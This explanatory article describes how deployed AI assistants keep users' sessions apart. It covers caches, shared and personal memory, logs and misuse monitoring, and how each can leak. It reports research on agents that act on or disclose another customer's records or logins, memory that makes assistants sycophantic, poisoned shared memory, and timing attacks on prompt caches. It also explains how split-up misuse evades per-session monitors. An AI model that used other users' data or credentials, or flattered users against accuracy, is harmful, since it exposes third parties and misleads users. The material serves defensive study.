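# Session isolation, cross-user learning and misuse detection in deployed AI assistants

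## What an assistant keeps after a session and who can use it

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that answers people in ordinary language and, in many products, carries out tasks for them. The same model answers every user, although each exchange looks like a private conversation to the person having it. Around the model, the company runs caches that avoid repeated computation, stores that hold notes for later, logs that record what happened, and filters that check for misuse.

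A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (an assistant that works through a task in many steps), with its own context. What remains after a session ends depends mostly on the systems around the model. What other users can receive from a session is a separate question from what the company running the assistant can see of it.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model, and they hold whatever the model can do without looking anything up. Every user of a given release gets the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's identifier stay the same for as long as that identifier exists, and an updated version gets a new identifier. In April 2024, after users complained that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic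 said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging file, in a remark reposted by the developer Simon Willison.

The context window is all the text the model can draw on while it writes an answer: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer itself. Anthropic compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a current flagship Claude model's window holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

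Software fills this window from scratch for every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. A developer who wants a conversation can send the earlier messages again with each request, or have OpenAI store the history and refer to it. On every turn, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, re-sends the full context, which Anthropic lists as the system prompt, the project's context, all prior messages and tool results, and then the new message. If a conversation gets too long for the window, the application can ask the model for a summary and continue from that.

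It follows that a model with fixed weights and no memory learns nothing from a conversation. Write W for the weights and C for the contents of the window. The model computes a probability for each possible next token,

P(next token | W, C),

the software picks a token, adds it to C, and repeats. Nothing in this loop writes to W. Training is a separate process, which compares the model's outputs with some target, adjusts the weights and saves a new file.

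Suppose a user tells the assistant that a tax form has a new number. The correction stays in C for the rest of the session, and the assistant's answers take account of it. When the session ends, C is gone and W is unchanged, so the next person to ask gets the old number, as does the same user in a new chat. S&P Global (2026) likewise says that what people describe as learning in commercial systems is mostly conditioning on the prompt. A larger window would not change this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to later interactions automatically.

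The usual way to let an agent learn between sessions without changing its weights is to give it an external memory. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this by giving agents 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. Agents without memory could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and their success rate stayed flat. In another condition, the agent received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and wrote a short rule into an external store. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of successful attempts rose from 0.248 to 0.397. The conditions were favourable, since the same tasks came back and the corrections were always right, and the company behind the study also makes the memory system. Still, the model's weights did not change, so the improvement came from what was in the store.

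Researchers are working on models that would change their weights during use. Lawfare defines this "continual learning" as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after initial training, based on what it encounters in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts it with an ordinary coding assistant, which developers freeze and evaluate before users spend months with the same version. If continual learning became normal in shared assistants, any session could change the responses other users get. The rest of this account assumes that weights stay frozen between releases, as providers now say they do.

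That leaves three places where something can remain.

A cache stores the results of recent computation so that the servers don't have to repeat it. When a model processes a prompt, it produces intermediate values, called key-value tensors, for each token. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the servers can reuse those values. OpenAI stores the tensors but not the text, and keeps them for at most 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews it. At OpenAI's usual rates for recent models, processing the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without a cache. A cache that works properly affects only speed and price, and the model still generates a new answer each time.

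A memory store holds information that the application can put back into the context window later. In the simplest case, the assistant writes down a user's preference in one chat, and the application inserts the note before the first message of a later chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the assistant to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues in his tattoos. Personal memory is information carried only between sessions of the same user. A store can also serve many users, which raises quite different problems.

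Logs record what passed through the system, for billing, repair or detecting abuse. For the API (the service through which developers send requests from their own software), OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature must save to work. The abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers. By default OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the need to prevent harm requires it. A conversation object stored as application state lasts until the customer deletes it. Microsoft records changes to its office assistant's memory in the customer organisation's audit logs, which that organisation's security analysts can search.

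### Four routes from one user to another

Session isolation means that nothing from one user's session reaches another user's session. Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, use the same assistant. If the weights W are fixed and Ben's context C contains nothing of Ana's, her words cannot alter the model's probabilities for his answer. Ana's activity can break isolation only if it changes Ben's context, the weights, the machines that serve him, or the rules the provider applies to him. In most of these cases it does so through shared state, which is stored information written during one user's session that can affect another's.

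An assistant can also involve people other than its user in ways that have little to do with this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, and its scope includes assistants that take in a bystander's speech or expose stored data to people sharing the assistant. Ana and Ben don't share a room or an account, so any information that passes between them goes through the system.

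Serving infrastructure can also pass information between users unintentionally. Ben may get a faster reply because Ana has just sent the same text, and he can infer from the speed that somebody sent it, as *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains. Faults can also pass the content itself from one user to another, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists colliding cache keys, routing errors and poor session isolation among the causes. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate their caches by organisation, which prevents cache sharing between two companies but not between two customers of the same company's app. OpenAI lets developers use separate cache keys for those customers.

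With shared memory, the influence on Ben is deliberate. Ana's agent works out a procedure and saves it, and Ben's agent retrieves it into his context. In Spark, the store that Tablan and colleagues used, everything an agent learns becomes available to all agents connected to the same memory, across sessions and users. Ben can therefore avoid repeating Ana's failures. But Ana's rule may hold only for her department, in which case using it can cause contamination, where shared state that was valid only for one user harms another user's results. An attacker's note can spread the same way, and Lin and colleagues stress that later sessions can keep retrieving it indefinitely. Microsoft advises enforcing the boundaries between users with deterministic software outside the model, because an instruction in a prompt is not a reliable barrier.

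Training takes longer but affects more users. The provider collects conversations or ratings, trains on them, and releases a model whose weights differ slightly because of Ana's data. The change can then affect Ben's sessions without any note in his context. This is the most thorough form of cross-user learning, which means using what some users did or said to improve or change the assistant for everyone. Contract terms can prevent this. For example, since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in.

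Monitoring affects other users only when the provider acts on the findings. Ben won't notice if the provider suspends Ana's account, but if it responds by tightening, for everybody, a filter that Ana slipped past, the assistant may refuse a harmless request from Ben. This can happen without a change to the model's weights. Anthropic names safety classifiers, the request router and the sampling logic as parts that can change while the model stays the same.

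The table compares the four. The periods are the ones the two companies publish for the services described above, and other products differ.

| Route | What it stores | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving infrastructure | Key-value tensors from recent prompts; saved conversation state | The serving machines; other users only through timing or a fault | Cache: 5 minutes or 1 hour from last use (Anthropic), at most 24 hours (OpenAI) | Cache entries expire unaided, though OpenAI offers no manual clearing; nobody can recall text that has already leaked |
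| Shared memory | Notes, rules and procedures, usually in plain language | Every agent with access to the store, and whoever runs it | Until a person or a pruning process removes it | Deleting one note is easy; finding later notes derived from it is harder |
| Training | Adjusted weights, and the conversations behind them | Nobody reads weights as text; all users get their effects | The life of the release, and of successors built on it | The provider has to withdraw the release or train another |
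| Monitoring and enforcement | Logs, classifier outputs, account decisions, filter settings | The provider, within its access rules; sometimes the customer | Logs up to 30 days by default (OpenAI's API); bans and filters until the provider lifts them | The provider can restore an account or a filter setting without retraining |

### Isolation between users is separate from provider visibility

Provider visibility is what the company running the assistant can read or compute from sessions. Strong isolation between users can coexist with high provider visibility, and weak isolation can coexist with low visibility.

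A chat can be isolated from other users and still be visible to the provider. Suppose a woman asks about a medical result in an application with memory switched off. Her text is not used for training and her cache is not shared, so no other user can receive any of it. But a classifier scans the conversation as it happens, and a copy may stay in an abuse-monitoring log for a month.

Suppose a team of engineers runs an agent on their employer's own server, using a model with downloadable weights, such as the Mistral Large model in the banking experiment. They all share a memory store, so by design one engineer's session can change what a colleague's agent does that same afternoon. The company that trained the model can't read any of this data, but the employer's administrators can read the whole store because they run the assistant. Keeping data on local machines also doesn't protect the people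 who use them from one another. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports tests in which one client could restore another's saved conversation.

A company may let software scan a conversation without storing it, store it without letting staff open it, or let staff read it. Zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, still permits scanning. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it does not retain the content, that its staff cannot review it, and that it does not train on enterprise data without consent. Only the promise about training concerns what other users might receive. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic holds cached tensors in memory until they expire.

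### Twenty harmless requests

Suppose a small clinic's rival tries to get it investigated. Over a week, twenty accounts each ask an assistant for help with a letter to a medical licensing board complaining about a long wait and a rude receptionist at the clinic. Taken alone, each request is one a real patient might make, and the assistant should help with it.

The model cannot detect this. When the twentieth request arrives, W is the same as it was at the first, and C contains only one patient's story. A single-session monitor, a classifier that judges each session without seeing any other, has the same limitation. It could catch the scheme only by flagging all complaints to licensing boards, including those from every honest patient. Only the repetition reveals the scheme, so detecting it requires access to all twenty requests. In practice this means a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence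 from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it to judge new sessions.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that harmful intent often becomes clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and mentioned people who coordinate across accounts. It acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction on its own, and previewed a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without showing staff the content.

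The provider can compare the twenty users' requests without passing anything from one user to another, so session isolation can stay intact. But the provider must keep some trace of each request after the session ends, perhaps less than the full text, and have a way to match it against the others. It doesn't know in advance which twenty accounts matter, so it has to keep such traces for a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Deleting everything after each answer protects those people, but it also leaves the provider unable to connect the twentieth letter to the earlier ones.

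Even a provider that sees all twenty letters may not be able to tell whether the complaints are genuine, because a clinic that treats its patients badly would prompt a similar set of letters. If the provider guesses wrong and blocks further complaints about the clinic, the next patient will be refused because of what other people wrote.

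## How user sessions are kept apart, and how they leak

Suppose Ben asks a shop's assistant to change the delivery address on his order. The application first authenticates him by establishing which account the request comes from. It then fills the context window, adding any notes or documents that a search finds for his account. Before processing this text, the serving machines check the cache for a matching opening. The model may call a tool, such as a search of the shop's customer records, and the application then returns the answer to Ben's screen. At each step, the system must ensure that the data is Ben's or that he is allowed to see it.

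Leaks at the early steps mostly come from ordinary software faults that can affect any website with user accounts. At the later steps, the model's behavior also affects whether data leaks.

### Signing in and loading the account

Once Ben has signed in, the server has an identifier for his account and must match all later data to it. ChatGPT failed to do this in March 2023 and leaked user data. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to a cache of user information. The servers used the cache to avoid querying the main database for every request.

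The library kept a pool of connections and reused them. A request put its query on one queue and took the reply from another. If the server cancelled a request after the query had gone out but before the reply came back, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could pick it up. Usually this caused a server error. But if the leftover data matched the type the new request expected, it looked valid, even when it belonged to someone else.

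At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from another active user's chat history, and the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible. The fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and only the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours. It couldn't rule out a small number of earlier cases.

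The language model played no part in this leak, and any company that used the library in the same way could have had the same problem. The servers had treated whatever came back on a connection as the answer to the latest query. OpenAI later added a check that data from the cache matches the requesting user. OpenAI's access to user data and logs also helped it respond, as it combined several data sources to work out whom to notify and searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right people.

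### Retrieving only the user's own records

An assistant with long-term memory searches its store for notes close in meaning to the current question. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory system for developers, keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on metadata such as a user ID.

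Giving each user a separate collection removes the need to filter queries by user, but each collection needs its own indexes, write log and configuration data. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes the choice between separate collections and a pooled store for the social media service RedNote, which has to manage memories for 400 million users. At that scale the overhead of separate collections matters. A pooled store spreads the overhead across all users, but it keeps their memories apart only if every query carries the right filter.

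Lin and colleagues give the requirement a formal definition, which they call principal-scoped retrieval. Let M be the stored memories, q a query and π the person asking. Each memory m has a scope, the set of people who may currently see it. A retrieval function R meets the requirement if, for every q and π,

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}.

The search must return only what the user is allowed to see, even if other material is relevant. A summary of several people's notes needs a separate check, because it can reveal their contents even if the search never returns the notes.

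*MemLeak* (2026), by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, studied what happens when this requirement is not met. As Lin and colleagues report, it traced leaks between users to retrieval from a shared store, which returned another user's entries. In experiments with synthetic users, three fixes each blocked the leak: partitioning the store, filtering by ownership metadata, and checking who owned the retrieved text before it reached the model. All three are conventional access controls, and none requires the model to identify whose data it has.

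It also matters whether the filter runs during or after the search. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested retrieval on artificial data in which different customers' documents were very similar. Without access control, 52% of queries returned another customer's material. Filtering the results after the search stopped the leaks, but it worked badly on large databases. The share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 100% with 100 passages in the database to 0.2% with 50,000, because other customers' passages had taken almost all the places before the filter removed them. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this trade-off.

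Filtering late can also leak information indirectly. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a fault in a memory system that reordered search results before removing other users' documents. Users received only their own documents, but the scores of those documents depended partly on the contents of other users' documents. The order did not change in the test, but a different collection could have produced a visible effect. The developers fixed the fault by removing other users' documents before reordering the results.

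Access rules have to cover every way of reaching a record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live memory service in May 2026 in which groups within one customer organisation had separate permissions. Fetching a note by its identifier worked in all 164 cases where the requester's group should have had no access, because the service checked only the organisation when fetching. Searching exposed the forbidden note in 43.9% of those cases, and it also missed 14.3% of the notes that the requester was allowed to see. The developers fixed the fetch fault the next day.

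### Prompt caches and response times

When users share a cache of processed prompts, the speed of Ben's replies can reveal something about Ana's request, even if every record lookup works correctly. Ben does not receive her text, so he has to guess it, send the guess and time the response. This is feasible when her request is a standard letter in which only a name or a diagnosis varies.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial providers shared cached prompts between accounts, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent, and sent one from one account, then another with the same first 95% from a second account. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. Without a shared cache, both sets of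 times should follow the same distribution. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported caching only when a difference as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all users. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. The audit showed that the timing signal existed, but the researchers controlled both accounts and did not recover a stranger's prompt.

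*Where the Savings Go* shows why delaying fast responses until they look like slow ones is not enough to prevent timing leaks. Servers generally take requests in order of arrival, so when one request skips work, those queued behind it finish earlier too. An attacker can send a guess surrounded by short requests of their own and time the short ones. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

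The study measures the attack by its advantage:

P(answer "cached" | text is cached) − P(answer "cached" | text is not cached).

An advantage of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it makes no errors. In tests that replayed real traffic on the researchers' own server at up to half its capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Positive results could still be unreliable, because the false positive rate could have been as high as 0.61%. At that rate, if only one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, as few as 14% of positive results would be right. The attack is much more useful against a short list of likely texts. In a test where the attacker knew when the victim would ask a question, the attack correctly identified which of four document passages the victim's assistant had retrieved 85% to 97% of the time, compared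 with 25% for guessing.

Giving each account its own cache closes this channel between accounts. To estimate the extra computation this requires, suppose 1,000 users send five requests each, all beginning with the same 10,000-token system prompt, and that cached results last long enough to be reused.

| Cache arrangement | Times the servers compute the system prompt | Tokens processed for it |
|---|---:|---:|
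| One global cache | 1 | 10,000 |
| One cache per user | 1,000 | 10 million |
| No cache | 5,000 | 50 million |

Per-user caching therefore needs 1,000 times as much computation for this prompt as a global cache, but only a fifth as much as no cache. In general, if n users send r requests each, the servers compute the prompt once with a global cache, n times with per-user caches and nr times with no cache. Per-user caches save 1 − 1/r of the computation needed without a cache, which is nothing if each person sends one request, 80% with five and 98% with fifty. They also keep the savings on the earlier turns of Ben's own conversation, which nobody else would normally send. But the servers have to store 1,000 copies of the same results, and they must compute the prompt again when a user returns after the cache has expired.

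A compromise is to share only the public opening of a prompt and separate everything after it. The servers would compute an application's system prompt once and keep each user's own text in a private cache. If the application adds that system prompt to every request, a cache match reveals only that somebody has recently used the application, so sharing it saves a lot of computation with very little loss of privacy. The serving software has to support this, however. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, each block of text gets a cache key that depends on the block before it, and the value that separates users goes into the first key. This separates the whole prompt, including the public part. To share the opening, vLLM would have to add that value where the private text begins.

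Deciding what counts as public is also hard. Everyone at a small firm may know the wording of a template for custody disputes, but the fact that a colleague has just used it may be private. *Where the Savings Go* finds that narrowing the shared content gives no general protection, because attackers can still test for whatever remains shared. It also proves that when a scheme tries to hide the matches, the benefit to a user with limited request rates is at most of order kε, where ε is the permitted leakage and k is the number of other accounts that wrote the shared content. With no leakage, the provider can still save computing costs, but users cannot get faster responses from one another's prompts.

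The study therefore recommends a separate cache for each trust domain, a group whose members don't need to be isolated from one another. One customer account may contain several such groups, so an app or reseller has to tell the provider which of its own customers to keep apart. Employees of the same company may also need isolation. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who may know sensitive information that other staff should not.

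### Tool calls on customer records

When Ben asks to change his order, the assistant may need to find his customer record. If he has signed in, its lookup tool can use his account identifier. Some customer service assistants instead ask for details such as a name and postcode, which two people may share.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with 87 simulated retail tasks. They added a second customer who shared the requester's name and zip code. The benchmark's search tool returned only the first match, without indicating that there was another. When the wrong customer came first, 13 agents built on various models changed that person's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations, and disclosed some of their data in 93%. Two of the newest models available in October 2026 still wrote to the wrong account about one time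 in five. When the right customer came first, the agents made no wrong changes.

These errors are largely due to the search tool, which showed the agent one record whether one or two matched, so the agent had little reason to ask which was meant. In separate tests, Zhao and colleagues had the tool show one record but report a total of two. The newest models always opened the second record and never acted without settling which was meant, whereas many earlier models acted on the record they were shown. More capable models can therefore avoid some of these errors, but only if the tool signals the ambiguity.

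The researchers then changed the retail search tool. These results come from simulated users who could give their street address if asked, and most are averages over both orders of the two customers:

- Showing every matching record cut wrong-account changes to 4%, but the agents revealed the other customer's details in 30% of conversations.
- Partly masking the addresses cut wrong changes to 1%. However, agents often read out both street names to ask which was right, and so named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could happen.
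- Having the server ask for the street, and return a record only if it matched, prevented both wrong changes and disclosures. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when there was only one customer.

The server withheld both records until the street matched, so the last result comes from the tool's design and would hold for any model, provided the user tells the truth. The street check does not replace authentication, since anybody who knows Ben's name and street could pass it.

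It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The researchers surveyed 418 lookup tools. Among the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate when more exist. But nearly all of these return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear. Four tools clearly returned only the first match, and three of them belonged to benchmarks. The rate of about one in four describes what agents do when two customers match and the lookup tool is bad, which is probably rare in most shops.

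### Failures that depend on the model

A model can disclose only what is in its context or what it memorised in training, so most of the failures above happen before the model has any choice to make. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) separates what enters the context from what the model then does with it. The researchers pooled 763 saved logins from 99 simulated users and asked agents to carry out tasks in apps such as email and shopping. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, searching the pooled logins put another user's login into the context. The researchers tried 54 ways of setting up the store, and only partitioning it by user removed the exposure.

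Yet agents rarely used the wrong login. One DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. But when the researchers ran a stress test in which they replaced the user's own login with somebody else's and labelled it as the user's record, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs.

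So and colleagues write the chance of harm as a product. Let E be the event that another user's login reaches the context, B that the agent acts with it, and S that the other user's account changes. In their setting,

P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B).

For Claude Sonnet 5 in the stress test, E was certain, the agent used the login in 31 of 35 runs, and the account changed in 15 of those 31. That gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or about 43%. Access control reduces the first factor, and a better model or clearer notes reduce the second. Stating the owner's name in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. However, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins, and writing the wrong owner's name restored much of the misuse. Naming owners is a useful second safeguard, but partitioning the store prevents the error whichever model the company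 uses.

An assistant sometimes needs information that only some of the people it answers may see. Suppose Ana's assistant knows her medical appointments because it manages her calendar, and a colleague asks it when she is free. Filtering data by owner doesn't help, because the assistant needs the appointments to do its job. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants withhold an owner's protected facts from people who should not receive them, without giving the model a rule for each fact. The assistants leaked the fact in 1,273 of 5,475 cases, or 23%. In the other 4,202 cases, they refused on policy grounds only 0.7% of the time and said they did not know 71.5% of the time. They withheld facts mostly because of poor memory, so an assistant that remembers more might also disclose more.

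Disclosures of this kind do arise from the model's choice of what to say. Prompt instructions cannot reliably prevent them, and Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that output filters cannot either. They propose that everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to see any content the model uses. Microsoft has applied this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product for adapting models to a company's data. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) takes a similar approach to memory. Before the application builds the prompt, the system checks that everyone who will see the answer is allowed to see each item.

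Under such a rule, Ana's assistant could answer her colleague from a list of free and busy times without loading the reason for an appointment. This works well if someone has already separated the two kinds of information and specified who may see each. If a single note contains both, the application must either withhold useful information or let the model decide how much to reveal.

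## Memory carried between sessions and shared among users

Shared memory is designed to relax session isolation, which personal memory leaves intact. An access rule determines who can see a stored note, but the note may still be out of date, or correct for the person it came from and wrong for another user.

### How personal memory works

Suppose Ana asks for a recipe and mentions that she has become a vegetarian. The model, or a second model that reads the conversation, selects this fact and writes a short note, which the application saves under her account. A month later, she asks for a restaurant recommendation. A search finds the note, and the application adds it to the context window with her question.

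Products differ in when they write the notes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves them as separate topics during the chat, so if a user mentions a changed deadline, the next conversation can take it into account. An older version of the memory feature, which a few organisations still use, summarises a user's chats every 24 hours.

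ChatGPT's memory feature began in 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI compares using it to talking with somebody who jots down a few things and forgets the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI added Dreaming, a background process that builds memory from past chats without the user asking. A stronger version followed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Silnější základ pro paměť ChatGPT* (2026), the Czech text of the announcement, says that the company designed this version to deal with stale and incorrect memories and to work for hundreds of millions of users.

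An assistant that searches its memory using only the user's opening request can miss a note that matters only later in the task. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on MemoryCode, a benchmark in which each simulated user has personal rules for how code should look. An agent scored 54.9 out of 100 with one search at the start, and 59.8 when it could also search the user's preferences while working.

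### What users can inspect and delete

Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. The table compares it with ChatGPT's memory, based on the two companies' descriptions in late 2026. Details vary by plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What memory draws on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Chats, and tasks in Anthropic's agent product Cowork when it runs in the cloud |
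| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details, and a list of sources under some answers | All stored topics, each open to editing or deletion |
| Sensitive subjects | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Health, religion, politics and similar subjects only if the user opts in; government ID and financial account numbers never |
| A chat without memory | A temporary chat, with personalisation off | An incognito chat, or an ordinary one with memory switched off before the first message |
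| After the user deletes a chat | Separate saved memories can remain | Memories from the chat remain |

Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what the assistant remembers from it. If Ana deletes a chat about her divorce, both ChatGPT and Claude can still keep a note that she is getting divorced and use it in a later answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but leaves the source in place. Claude's "pause" setting also keeps existing memories for later, while "reset" deletes them permanently.

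The list of sources under a ChatGPT answer may also leave out some of the information that shaped the answer, so a user who gets an odd recommendation can't always trace it to a particular note.

These controls cover personalisation but do not determine what the provider can see. Turning memory off in ChatGPT does not stop what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. It also does not affect whether the company trains on a personal account's chats, which a separate setting controls. In Anthropic's plans for organisations, an owner cannot view a member's individual memories in the product, but standard data exports include them.

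### Measured gains and harms of personalisation

Memory helps a lot when a task depends on what the user has said before. VitaBench 2.0 is a benchmark of simulated errands, such as ordering food and booking travel, for people whose preferences emerge over many conversations. Hu and colleagues tested four models on it. The agents completed 6% to 9% of tasks without memory and 18% to 27% with access to the user's own preferences. On MemoryCode, scores rose from 1–3 to 57–77. These benchmarks are built around personal preferences, so they are weak evidence of how much memory helps with an ordinary factual question.

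A test by Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, has a similar limit. They gave assistants vague questions such as "What should I focus on next?", and a judging model rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers used a synthetic user's profile. With GPT-4o, their memory system scored 4.69 and took 7.5 seconds per answer. Pasting the whole profile and the current task into the prompt scored 4.61 and took 19.2 seconds. The scores measure whether the answers used the stored information, not whether a real person would have found them better.

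OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences, and stays current. A note that someone is planning a party for next Saturday, for example, is out of date by that Sunday. According to company results reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, which still left about a quarter of the results wrong.

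Memory may also encourage sycophancy, where an assistant flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Lin and colleagues describe PASB, a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers examine the agent in a new one. Some stored notes were worded more confidently than the user's original claim. If Ana wonders whether gluten causes her headaches and the assistant records that she has a gluten intolerance, it may later confirm a belief she was never sure of. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less, so the wording was at least part of the cause. Recording who made a claim and how sure they were seems like an easy improvement.

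An assistant can also violate a user's privacy by revealing a true fact in the wrong context, such as mentioning her health in a letter to her landlord. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a benchmark called CIMemories, which found that the more facts an assistant accumulates about one user, the more often it reveals some of them in tasks where they don't belong. Session isolation doesn't prevent this because no other user's session is involved.

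### Sharing procedures while keeping preferences private

Coworkers who use the same assistant may each have to teach it the same thing, because their histories are kept separate. Pooling the histories would help, but it would also mix their preferences. Hu and colleagues built ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users and keeps preferences private.

What enters ShareMem's common pool is a short procedure, which the researchers call an experience. It names the preferences an agent should check and leaves out their values. For ordering a drink, it might tell the agent to look up the user's preferred temperature before placing the order. Write E for the experiences from Ben's own sessions, S for the shared pool and P for Ben's preferences. For each task, his agent starts with

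the 5 best matches from E ∪ S, and the 10 best matches from P.

It can search P again as it works. The software fixes whose preferences it searches, so no query from Ben's agent can reach Ana's.

New experiences enter the pool in two steps. A language model first updates Ana's own collection from her session, with instructions to replace her particular values with blanks. If it accepts a change there, it then decides separately whether to add, replace or remove anything in the shared pool. On MemoryCode, this left pools of 1 to 40 entries, compared with more than 460 when every new experience was added. The smaller pools also gave better scores, probably in part because near-copies no longer competed for the five places.

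The table shows the gains over an otherwise identical system in which users had only their own experiences and preferences. Mind2Web, the one benchmark here without personal preferences, tests agents on recorded web pages.

| Benchmark | Score with own memory (Qwen 3.6-27B) | Score with ShareMem (same model) | Gain across four models, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mind2Web | 43.1 | 47.2 | 2.4 to 4.1 |
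| VitaBench 2.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| MemoryCode | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.2 to 2.9 |

These gains are consistent but small compared with the effect of personal memory, and they depend on the user lacking relevant experience. Hu and colleagues tested this by reassigning the same Mind2Web tasks among simulated users. Sharing added 4.1 points when users had no earlier experience with the website a task involved. It added 1.3 points when they had such experience for about half the tasks, and the gain disappeared when they had it for nearly all of them. Sharing should therefore help a new employee more than one who has done the same job for a year.

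The quality of the shared material matters even more. The main Mind2Web results used correct demonstrations by people. When agents' own attempts, including failed ones, replaced all of these demonstrations, ShareMem's score fell from 46.6 to 40.7 and the score of the system without sharing fell from 41.9 to 40.4, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. The VitaBench results are more encouraging, because agents there learned only from their own fully successful tasks and sharing still helped. But the benchmark provided a reliable check of success, which a deployed assistant often doesn't have.

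To test the separation, Hu and colleagues built a comparison system that also shared preferences. It labelled each preference with the user it came from, told the agent that only the current user's preferences were authoritative, and reserved seven of ten places for that user's preferences. Its average score was lower than ShareMem's for every model on both benchmarks that include preferences. On MemoryCode, its average score for three of the four models was also lower than that of a system with only the user's own preferences and no experiences.

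The researchers then audited this comparison system's failures. In one, the user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had once ordered it that way. In another, an agent booked business class for someone whose task required economy. They confirmed misuse of another user's preference in 235 of 6,809 failed VitaBench tasks and 166 of 4,904 failed MemoryCode tasks, or about 3.4% of each. For one model on MemoryCode, the share was 10.7%.

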